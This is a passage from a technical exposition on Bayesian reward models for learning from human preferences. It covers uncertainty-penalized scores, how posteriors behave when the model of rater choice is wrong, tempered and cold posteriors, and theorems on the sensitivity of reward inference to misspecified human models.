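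Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles, because a handful of members is too few to estimate skew and higher moments. Even the variance estimate is imprecise. For Gaussian scores, its relative error with $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. A small ensemble can also miss a rare dissenting view. If each new member has a 20% chance of flagging the response, an ensemble of five contains no dissenter about a third of the time, and all the rules then return 2.

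The form of the penalty can also change the winner when the posterior is Gaussian. In the two-feature example at $\lambda = 1$, subtracting one standard deviation favors B, while subtracting the variance with coefficient 1 favors A, by 0.95 to 0.81. Variance is in squared units of reward, so its coefficient is meaningful only once the reward scale is fixed, and that scale depends on the assumed temperature. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $b$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty that keeps the trained language model close to its starting point. This removes a free parameter, but they acknowledge that the two quantities have different roles and need not be equal. They also note that a freely tuned penalty may have been compensating for miscalibrated variances, which a fixed coefficient cannot do. *RewardUQ* shows how much the units can differ between methods, since it forms intervals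 by multiplying the standard deviation by 2 for an ensemble of small networks and by 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) rescales the penalty by the average uncertainty of all samples seen so far. If the average is taken over A and B alone, A wins at both $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so the flip disappears. However, the rescaled penalties no longer reflect the overall level of uncertainty, and would stay the same if every standard deviation doubled.

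Combining methods adds more assumptions. Yang and colleagues average several Laplace reward models and divide the average variance by the number of models, which treats the models as independent. With five models, B's standard deviation at $\lambda = 1$ would fall from 1.09 to 0.49, and its score would rise from 0.91 to 1.51. But all five models would use the same prior for feature 2, and training more of them adds no information about that feature.

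### Tails, and the case for optimism

Two distributions with the same mean and variance can still produce different effective rewards, and where data are missing, the prior again determines which distribution applies. In this example, feature 1 keeps its Gaussian, $\lambda = 1$, $b = 0.75$, and the weight of feature 2 has one of three distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Response A scores 0.97 in every case.

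| Distribution of the second weight | Its contribution to B's score | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 with equal probability | −0.53 | 1.34 | B |
| Gaussian | −0.67 | 1.20 | B |
| Laplacian | −1.65 | 0.22 | A |

The Laplacian distribution, which shares only a name with the Laplace approximation, has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Ramachandran and Amir suggested both it and the Gaussian as priors, so neither is an unusual choice. For $b$ below about 0.71, the average of $e^{-r/b}$ under the Laplacian is infinite, and B's score becomes minus infinity. For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest rules based on quantiles, such as the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. These rules give finite scores here, but the user has to choose the fraction, and that choice affects the score. In the ensemble of ten, the worst fifth averages −2 and the worst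 two fifths average 0.

The adversary is itself an assumption, and Bayesian inference does not supply it. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula from a standard way of treating reward maximization as inference. It introduces an event "this response is optimal" with probability proportional to $e^{r/b}$ and takes the starting language model as the prior over responses. Averaging over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule gives

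$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{opt}} = b\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/b}\big] \;\ge\; \mu .$$

Under the optimistic formula, uncertainty raises the score, because a response that might be excellent gains more from its good outcomes than it loses from its bad ones. At $b = 0.25$, the response that split the ensemble scores 1.94, compared with −1.60 under the pessimistic formula. For a Gaussian, the two scores are equally far above and below the mean. In the two-feature example with $b = 1$, weakening the prior from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0.1$ while keeping the same comparisons lowers B's pessimistic score from 1.4 to −3.1 and raises its optimistic score from 2.6 to 7.1.

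## What a posterior converges to when the model of the data is wrong

More comparisons usually reduce the prior's influence on a reward estimate, but they do not correct a wrong likelihood. If raters do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, possibly around the wrong reward function.

### The closest member of a wrong model

When the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate as the number of observations $n$ grows. Its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, then includes the true parameter in about 95% of repeated data sets, a frequency called the interval's coverage.

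Under misspecification, no parameter value reproduces the true distribution $p_0$ of the data. The posterior then concentrates around the value $\theta^*$ that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model,

$$D(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(Y)}{p_\theta(Y)}\right].$$

The log posterior odds between two parameter values equal their log prior odds plus a sum over the observations, and each observation adds, on average, the difference between the two values' divergences from the truth. If one value's divergence is smaller by 0.01, a thousand observations typically multiply the odds in its favor by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, even if both values are far from the truth.

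Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit of some feature, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model except that they answer at random 10% of the time, the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. A modeler fits a Bradley–Terry model with a single weight and no allowance for random answers. If half the pairs differ by one unit of the feature and half by four, the posterior converges to a weight of 0.70 instead of 1. If all pairs differ by one unit, it converges to 0.89, and if all differ by four, to 0.66. The limit depends on which pairs the raters saw, whereas under a correct model the choice of pairs would affect only how fast the posterior narrows. With 1,000 comparisons from the even mixture, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.043, so the true weight lies about seven standard deviations from the posterior mean.

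The posterior need not settle on one value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that it ends up inside a set, the asymptotic carrier, which may contain several points, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example of how this can happen. Their model contains only two coins, with a 20% and an 80% chance of heads, while the real coin is fair, so both are equally far from the truth. The same problem arises if one candidate reward function predicts that raters will choose the sourced response 80% of the time, the other predicts 20%, and raters are in fact evenly split. If 55 of 100 raters happen to choose the sourced response, the posterior odds are about a million to one in favor of the 80% candidate.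 An imbalance at least that large, in either direction, occurs in about 37% of samples, and a later sample may favor the 20% candidate just as strongly.

*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even when the model is wrong. A Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward has at most one closest point if the comparisons vary in every feature direction, because its expected log-likelihood is then strictly concave. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, and bounds the speed of convergence using the complexity of the model and the prior probability near the closest point.

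Approximate inference can converge to the same wrong value as the exact posterior. Wang and Blei proved this in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* for variational methods, which replace the posterior with the nearest member of a simpler family of distributions.

### Two measures of spread

Convergence to the closest point would do less harm if the posterior's width at least showed how precisely the data locate that point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in general it does not. Two matrices enter their result. $V$ is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at $\theta^*$, and $J$ is the covariance of its gradient from one observation to the next. For large $n$,

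$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{V^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{covariance of the estimate} \approx \frac{V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance. The estimate varies between data sets because the average gradient at $\theta^*$ varies. $J$ measures that variation, and $V^{-1}$ converts it into variation in the estimate. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature $V$. If the model is correct, $J = V$ and the two expressions agree. Otherwise they usually differ, and more data does not reduce the relative difference because both shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

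Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the effect with a normal model that assumes a standard deviation of 1. The posterior centers on the right mean whatever the true standard deviation is. But a nominal 95% interval covers the mean only 67% of the time if the true standard deviation is 2, and 16% of the time if it is 10. If it is 0.5, coverage is 99.99%, so the interval is much wider than necessary.

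In the example with random answers, the sandwich formula gives a standard deviation of 0.046, so the reported 0.043 is only about 5% too small. Almost all the error comes from the posterior being centered on the wrong weight. A sandwich interval would not help much, because it is designed to cover the closest weight, 0.70, rather than the true weight, 1. With independent yes-or-no choices, $J$ differs from $V$ only if the fitted choice probabilities are wrong. Large errors in the posterior's width are more likely when the comparisons depend on one another.

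### Copied labels and a shared bias

Suppose every comparison in a data set appears four times and the modeler treats the copies as new observations. The log-likelihood and its curvature become four times as large, which halves the posterior standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior. In the one-parameter model, 100 comparisons that favored the sourced response 80% of the time gave a standard deviation of 0.24. With the copies, it falls to 0.12, although they add no information.

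The sandwich formula corrects this if it treats the four copies as one unit. Each unit's gradient is then four times as large, so the gradient's variance is 16 times as large, while the curvature is four times as large. The formula divides the gradient's variance by the square of the curvature, and since $16/4^2 = 1$, the result is the original variance. If the formula treats the copies as independent, it gives the same error as before.

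Real preference data contain milder forms of copying, such as one rater judging many similar pairs. If 200 raters each answer 50 equally informative comparisons, and each rater's errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the true variance of the estimate is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$ times what it would be with independent errors. A model that assumes independence therefore reports a standard deviation that is too small by a factor of 2.4.

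*Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) tests a way to correct posterior standard deviations when the model is wrong. The method estimates each observation's influence on a posterior average from the covariance, across posterior samples, between that observation's log-likelihood and the quantity being averaged. For grouped data, it estimates one influence per group. In four simulation studies, the posterior standard deviation was substantially too small, while the corrected standard error closely matched that of a bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data. The correction requires only one fit, and Luo and Ji report that it takes about a sixtieth of the computation of a typical bootstrap.

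A bias shared by every rater is harder to detect because it causes no disagreement in the data. Suppose all raters overvalue confident wording, which makes a response's estimated reward 0.5 too high, and suppose the posterior standard deviation is $5/\sqrt n$.

| Comparisons | Reported standard deviation | Error in standard deviations | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 83% |
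| 400 | 0.25 | 2 | 48% |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 10 | almost 0% |

Subtracting one standard deviation to get a pessimistic score offsets the bias at 100 comparisons. At 10,000, it removes only 0.05 of a bias that is still 0.5. Neither the sandwich formula nor grouping by rater helps, because both measure variation within the data and this error is the same in every answer. Detecting the error requires information from outside the comparisons, such as a different kind of judgment or a known correct answer.

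### A posterior that spreads over bad models

Bayesian inference can go wrong even when the model contains the correct prediction rule. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a linear regression in which the outcome depended on four covariates, each with a coefficient of 0.1. They used a Bayesian model that averaged over regressions with up to 50 or 100 covariates, and they assumed that all observations were equally noisy. In the misspecified version, each point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with every covariate and the outcome exactly zero, and the remaining points had doubled noise variance. The model still contained the true regression function and the correct average noise variance.

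Standard Bayesian inference performed excellently when the model was correct, but when the data included easy points, it put most of its probability on regressions with far too many covariates. Up to about 100 observations, its average squared error was around three times that of the best available model, and the errors were larger than the posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited covariates, though their simulations cannot prove this.

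The two-coin model helps explain the failure. A posterior split evenly between the coins predicts heads with the correct probability, $\tfrac12(0.2+0.8) = 0.5$, although neither coin does. The average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, is 0.69 for the combined prediction and 0.92 for a coin drawn at random from the posterior. Bayesian updating favors good combined predictions, so a mixture of poor models can do well by this measure. In the regression experiment, mixtures of overly complex models gained in the same way because together they could imitate noise that varies from point to point, but this made their predictions of the mean worse.

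Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way, but the effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little noise. Changing the prior usually did not help. One prior from the regression literature worked well at first but failed badly once the share of easy points rose.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The usual repair reduces the weight of the data. A generalized posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

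$$p_\eta(\theta \mid \mathcal D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\; p(\mathcal D \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the posterior equals the prior. If the data contain four copies of every comparison, $\eta = 1/4$ recovers the original posterior exactly. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) discusses another case with an exact answer. If a normal model assumes standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true value is $\sigma_0$, the right rate is $(\sigma/\sigma_0)^2$, which exceeds 1 when the data are less noisy than the model assumes.

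*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews a justification for Bayes' rule that does not require a true model. Bayes' rule gives the distribution over parameters that minimizes expected loss on the data plus KL divergence from the prior. When the loss does not come from the log-likelihood of a correct model, its scale relative to the divergence is arbitrary, so someone has to choose it.

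In practice nobody knows the right learning rate, so Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses one from the data. It goes through the observations in order and, for each candidate rate, computes the expected loss from predicting the next observation with a single parameter drawn from the current posterior. It then picks the rate with the smallest total loss. Scoring single draws instead of the combined prediction removes the advantage of mixtures of bad models. In their experiments, SafeBayes chose rates well below 1 when the model was wrong (about 0.4 in one case) and avoided most of the damage from the wrong model.

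Choosing the rate by marginal likelihood failed in the same experiments, because marginal likelihood measures how good the combined prediction is. This failure also matters for reward models. In ridge regression, lowering the rate from 1 to $\eta$ gives the same fitted weights as raising the prior precision from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/\eta$. Empirical Bayes, which tunes $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood, also regularized far too little in this setting.

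Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods of choosing the learning rate. Holmes and Walker's method matches the expected information gain to its value under a correct model. Lyddon and colleagues' method matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap. Syring and Martin's method adjusts the rate until credible intervals cover the original estimate in the desired share of bootstrap samples. In the normal example, SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's method lost coverage as the error in the model grew, while the other two methods kept it at 95%. In linear regressions whose noise depended strongly on a covariate, only Syring and Martin's method reached 95% coverage.

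All four methods failed in a logistic regression, the setting closest to the Bradley–Terry model. The task was to find the treatment effect at which half of patients report feeling better, but the true response curve was a mixture of two normal curves instead of a logistic one. Coverage was poor throughout when the assumed curve was badly wrong. When it was only mildly wrong, coverage was reasonable but fell as data accumulated. The posterior converged to the wrong threshold, and changing its width does not change where it converges. Replacing the likelihood with a loss that counts misclassified patients restored 95% coverage when Syring and Martin's method set the rate.

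Even when only the posterior's width is wrong, one rate generally cannot correct it for every parameter. Dividing the whole posterior covariance by $\eta$ gives the sandwich covariance only if $J = V/\eta$, so the model must understate the variance by the same factor in every direction. Suppose the comparisons that vary in feature 1 appear four times each and those that vary in feature 2 appear once. The correct rate is $\eta = 1/4$ for feature 1 and $\eta = 1$ for feature 2, so using 1/4 for both needlessly doubles the error bar for feature 2. Jewson describes methods that match the sandwich covariance by adjusting the curvature separately for each direction, but they still leave the center at $\theta^*$.

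### Whether data wash out the prior

Jewson argues that a wrong model is more troublesome than a wrong prior, because the prior's influence fades as the sample grows and the model's error generally does not. This is right for a model with a few well-measured parameters. In the one-parameter model, the prior's share of the precision falls from 6% at 100 comparisons to about 0.06% at 10,000, while a shared bias stays at 0.5.

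The argument assumes a fixed number of parameters and data about all of them. A reward head with thousands of weights may not meet this condition. If the two options in every comparison have the same value of feature 2, the model is equally close to the truth at every value of that feature's weight, and Berk's asymptotic carrier is an entire line. Along that line, the prior alone determines the posterior at any learning rate. $V$ has no inverse there, so the 2012 theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart does not apply.

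Rare features cause a similar problem, because the prior's influence on their weights fades slowly. Suppose a feature differs by one unit in one comparison out of 1,000. Each such comparison adds at most 0.25 to the precision of the feature's weight. With $\lambda = 1$, the prior still supplies at least 80% of that precision after 1,000 comparisons, and its share falls to 10% only after at least 36,000 comparisons. If the developers also switch to a larger network with more features, the prior may never lose its influence.

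One of Grünwald and van Ommen's control experiments shows that a poor prior can worsen inference even when the likelihood is correct. They fitted all 50 covariates to data from the correct model, with a prior variance about 1,000 times too large for the true coefficients. SafeBayes had smaller errors than standard Bayesian inference because a lower learning rate gave more weight to the prior, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero.

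In a reward model, a wrong likelihood can cause most of the error for responses similar to those raters have often compared, while a wrong prior can cause most of the error for responses that rely on features raters have rarely or never compared.

### Sharpened posteriors in neural networks

Learning rates below 1 widen the posterior, but for a time the evidence from neural networks seemed to favor narrowing it. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) raised the whole posterior, prior included, to the power $1/T$ for a temperature $T$. A temperature of 1/4 has the same effect as copying every observation four times and raising the prior to the fourth power. On an image-classification task, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, and temperatures below 1/10 improved both accuracy and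 log loss. On a film-review classification task, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Researchers named this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect.

Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampling method and found it accurate, which suggested that the effect came from the prior or the likelihood. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) disputed the effect. It reported near-optimal performance at $T = 1$ and attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same images. Later work found that the effect sometimes persisted even when the model properly accounted for the altered copies, so augmentation could not fully explain it. Other researchers blamed the likelihood, because curators filter and clean standard image collections. If the labels are cleaner than the model assumes, a sharper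 posterior is appropriate, as in the normal example with a rate above 1. Another explanation was that Gaussian priors suit neural networks poorly, and heavy-tailed priors weakened the effect in some experiments.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested how much the approximation contributes to the cold posterior effect. They combined seven approximate methods with up to four families of prior on three image data sets, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The effect was pronounced for variational methods that treat the weights as independent, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weak for ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space. The family of prior made little difference, but they held each prior's settings fixed and tested on the same kind of images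 as in training, so the result is weak evidence about inputs for which the prior determines the uncertainty. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also improved the performance of reinforcement-learning agents whose exploration depends on their uncertainty.

A temperature that improves predictions can still make a pessimistic score misleading. In the Laplace approximation, cooling leaves the estimated rewards unchanged and multiplies every standard deviation by $\sqrt T$, including those in directions without data. In the example with two features, $T = 0.01$ reduces response B's standard deviation from 3.19 to 0.32 at $\lambda = 0.1$. This raises B's pessimistic score from −1.19 to 1.68, above A's, even though no comparison tested feature 2.

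## Theorems on inferring rewards with a wrong model of human behavior

If the model of human choice is wrong, the posterior converges to the reward that best fits the data under that model, which may be close to the true reward or far from it. Theorists have mainly studied this distance in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm infers a reward function from a person's actions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude that better models of people lead to better reward estimates and that small errors in the model rarely do much harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very slight error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The two papers measure the error in the reward differently, and the first averages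 over cases while the second looks for the worst case.

### A small error in the model and a large error in the reward

Hong and colleagues compare a person's true policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the policy the algorithm assumes. The algorithm selects the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed policy. They measure the error in the model by the KL divergence from the true policy to the assumed one, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true parameters $\theta^*$.

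Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data set and any assumed policy, they construct a true policy that diverges from the assumed one by as little as they like in every situation, yet $\tilde\theta$ misses $\theta^*$ by at least half the width of the parameter range. They do this by raising the probability of actions in tiny intervals around the observed actions, but only when the reward is $\theta^*$. These intervals barely affect the divergence, because it averages over all actions, but the likelihood depends only on the observed actions, where the two policies differ enormously.

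In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines which end of the range has the higher reward. The data contain one action, near 1, so the algorithm infers a parameter near 1. The true parameter is near 0, but when the parameter is that low, the person chooses from a tiny interval around that action a billion times as often as the model assumes. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, the divergence is only about 0.01, and the person would choose from the interval less than once in 1,000 actions. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the data set would be very unusual and because the person's bias has to favor exactly the actions in the data.

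### A bound on the average error

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downward everywhere by at least some constant $c > 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the true policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the right-hand side averages over the situations $s$ that the person encounters, with both policies evaluated at the true reward.

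With unlimited data, the estimate $\tilde\theta$ minimizes the assumed model's average log loss. The loss has curvature at least $c$, so it is at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ higher at $\theta^*$ than at $\tilde\theta$. This difference equals the divergence at $\theta^*$ minus the divergence at $\tilde\theta$. A divergence cannot be negative, so the difference is at most the divergence at $\theta^*$, which proves the bound.

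The bound on the error depends heavily on the constant $c$. In the earlier example with random answers, the fitted weight was 0.70 instead of 1, and the average divergence at the true weight is about 0.020. If the modeler knows that the weight lies between 0 and 1, $c$ is 0.197 and the error can be at most 0.45, compared with an actual error of 0.30. If the weight could be as large as 3, $c$ falls to about 0.0001 and the bound rises to about 20, which is useless. For a feature that never differs within a pair, $c$ is zero and there is no bound.

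The bound on the squared reward error is proportional to the divergence, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error takes a hundredfold smaller divergence. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is optimal when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

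They also derive bounds for particular biases. One is myopia, which they model as a discount factor $\gamma^*$ that is too low; a discount factor is the number that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the algorithm assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this gives 500, far too large to guarantee anything. The case for optimism therefore rests largely on experiments.

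### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. The person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the person either underestimated this rate or gave too little weight to later rewards. The algorithm had to infer which of 64 candidate values between 1 and 4 the goal had. With either bias, the reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

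The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from data sets of 10,000 observations. Some demonstrators had wrong beliefs about the effect of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

To study real biases, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then blended this imitation policy into the assumed policy in growing proportions. As the assumed policy approached the human one, both the divergence and the reward error fell, and the researchers saw no sign of a small divergence causing a large reward error.

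However, each of these experiments had only one unknown number, and the demonstrations were informative about it. A reward head with thousands of weights has directions that the data barely cover, where $c$ is close to zero. The results are good evidence about features that the data cover well, but weak evidence about the rest.

### Measuring error by the ordering of policies

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its parameters a lot but doesn't change anyone's choices. Every choice reverses, however, if the multiplier goes from 0.01 to −0.01, which is a tiny change in the parameters. Their own distance depends on how two reward functions rank policies, and runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. Most pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, which means they are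 nearly unrelated. Up to constant factors, the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimizing one reward function in place of the other, as a share of the range of possible outcomes.

Under their definition, an assumed model of behavior is robust to a true model, to within $\varepsilon$, if every reward function that explains the person's behavior under the assumed model lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the person's true reward function. The assumed model must also be able to explain any behavior the true model might produce, and must recover the reward to within $\varepsilon$ when it is correct. For the standard models of noisy choice, they prove that the assumed model is robust exactly when the person acts as it would predict for some reward function within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*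 (2026) starts from a similar condition and proves that the learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert's own behavior does, apart from the usual estimation error.

Most modeling errors do not meet this condition. No continuous model is robust to small changes in behavior. For example, if response A is better than B by 0.01, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters choose A 50.25% of the time. If A is worse by 0.01, it predicts 49.75%. A bias of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. The same happens in any continuous model, because reward functions that differ very little produce nearly the same behavior but can rank policies in opposite ways.

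Excluding very small reward functions does not help, because adding 100 to the score of both responses makes the reward function large without affecting any choice. The difference between the scores is still 0.01. However, this also means that choosing the wrong response lowers the person's reward by only 0.01. The mistake is negligible under squared distance but total under Skalse and Abate's distance, which disregards the scale of the reward. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from cases like this one.

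### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about the environment

Errors in the discount factor can do more damage. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go from a start state to an end state directly, for zero reward, or through a middle state. The table shows two reward functions for the detour, with numbers chosen to illustrate their argument.

| Reward for the first step | Reward for the second step | Value of the detour at discount 0.99 | Value at discount 0.98 |
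|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −197 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 cannot distinguish the two reward functions, since the detour is better by 1 under both. At 0.98, the detour is better under one and worse under the other. If a person discounts at 0.98 and an algorithm assumes 0.99, the algorithm may infer a reward function that leads to the wrong choice. A smaller mistake in the discount factor has the same effect if the rewards are larger. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions matter, even a tiny mistake can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

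Wrong beliefs about the results of actions cause the same problem. In a version of the grid example, the ground is slippery, so a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give 1 on average, so a person with either reward function behaves the same way on slippery ground. On firm ground, a step to the right always goes straight, so only a person with the first reward function would go right.

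The counterexamples rely on extreme rewards that nearly cancel. If the reward at each step were between -10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the value of the two-step detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions could remove some counterexamples, but the modeler would then have to be sure that the restricted set contains the true reward function. A reward model that scores complete responses has no discount factor or transition model to get wrong, so these theorems matter mainly for systems that infer rewards from sequences of actions. The argument about small changes in behavior applies to both kinds of system.

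### Why a wrong temperature preserves the ordering

Misjudging the temperature of choice is a common mistake that is harmless by this standard. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it leaves the ordering of policies intact, because a wrong inverse temperature $\beta$ multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number. The proof covers only estimated rewards, and a wrong temperature can still reorder pessimistic scores, as the earlier calculation showed.

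The theorem also requires a single temperature for all choices. Suppose raters judge mathematics with $\beta = 2$ and style with $\beta = 1$, and a modeler assumes 1 for both. Response A is better in mathematics by 0.8, and response B is better in style by 1, so B is better overall by 0.2. The modeler, using comparisons that vary one quality at a time, infers that A is better in mathematics by 1.6 and ranks A above B by 0.6.

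The 2023 paper measures success only by whether the ordering of policies or the best policy stays exactly the same. The usual model of noisy choice meets the weaker standard, recovering the best policy, whenever the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least sometimes. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior is not robust to any error.

The quantity that people compare matters too. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question the assumption that people judge clips of behavior by the total reward earned during the clip. In one example, a car speeds toward a wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, even though the second shows better driving. They instead assume that people judge how far each clip falls short of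 optimal behavior. They prove that unlimited data generated this way is enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies, which the standard assumption does not guarantee. Their model also predicted people's choices in a grid world better. The two assumptions predict the same preferences when both clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the difference matters for partial clips like those that Christiano and colleagues showed.

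### Where the two results part

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | Squared distance between parameters | Change in the ranking of policies |
| Identifiability | Exactly one reward function fits best | Many reward functions may fit equally well |
| Guarantee sought | Small error on average over data sets | Small error for every reward function, with unlimited data |
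| Restrictions | Strong log-concavity for the positive result | None needed; most results extend to restricted sets of reward functions |

Skalse and Abate criticize the positive result of Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and for relying on strong log-concavity, which they call opaque. Hong and colleagues list both as limitations. Skalse and Abate's own definition of robustness is too strict in one respect, because a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail it. They describe a weaker version that requires robustness only on a set of likely reward functions. If the true reward function lies in that set with probability $1-\delta$, the algorithm returns a member of the set whenever one fits, and the model is robust on the set, then the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least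 $1-\delta$.

### What carries over to a posterior

Both papers study algorithms that return a single reward function. With enough data, a posterior concentrates on the same parameters that maximum likelihood approaches. If those parameters are unique and the prior does not exclude them, Hong and colleagues' bound therefore also limits how far the posterior's center can be from the true reward, but it does not apply to the posterior's width.

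With little data, a posterior can be much safer than a point estimate. In the example with one action near 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is near 1, although the true parameter is near 0. Under the same assumed model, the likelihood is only about 2.7 times as high at 1 as at 0, so a posterior from a uniform prior still covers the whole range. This advantage shrinks if further observations have the same bias.

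When two options are nearly tied, the posterior also stays uncertain about their ranking until there is a lot of data. Suppose a bias turns a true 50.25% preference for A into an observed 49.75%. The posterior standard deviation of the difference in reward is about $2/\sqrt n$ under a weak prior, so zero lies within two standard deviations of the estimate until there are about 160,000 comparisons of that pair. The posterior becomes confident in the wrong ranking only with more data than that.

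When several reward functions explain the behavior equally well, a posterior keeps all of them and weights them by the prior, but the true one may not be among them. In the detour example, if the true rewards are −197 and 200 and the person discounts at 0.98, the person usually takes the direct route. A model that assumes 0.99 predicts the opposite for these rewards, so the posterior eventually rules them out. It keeps every reward function that makes the direct route better by 1 at a discount factor of 0.99. The spread among these comes from the prior and does not account for the wrong discount factor.

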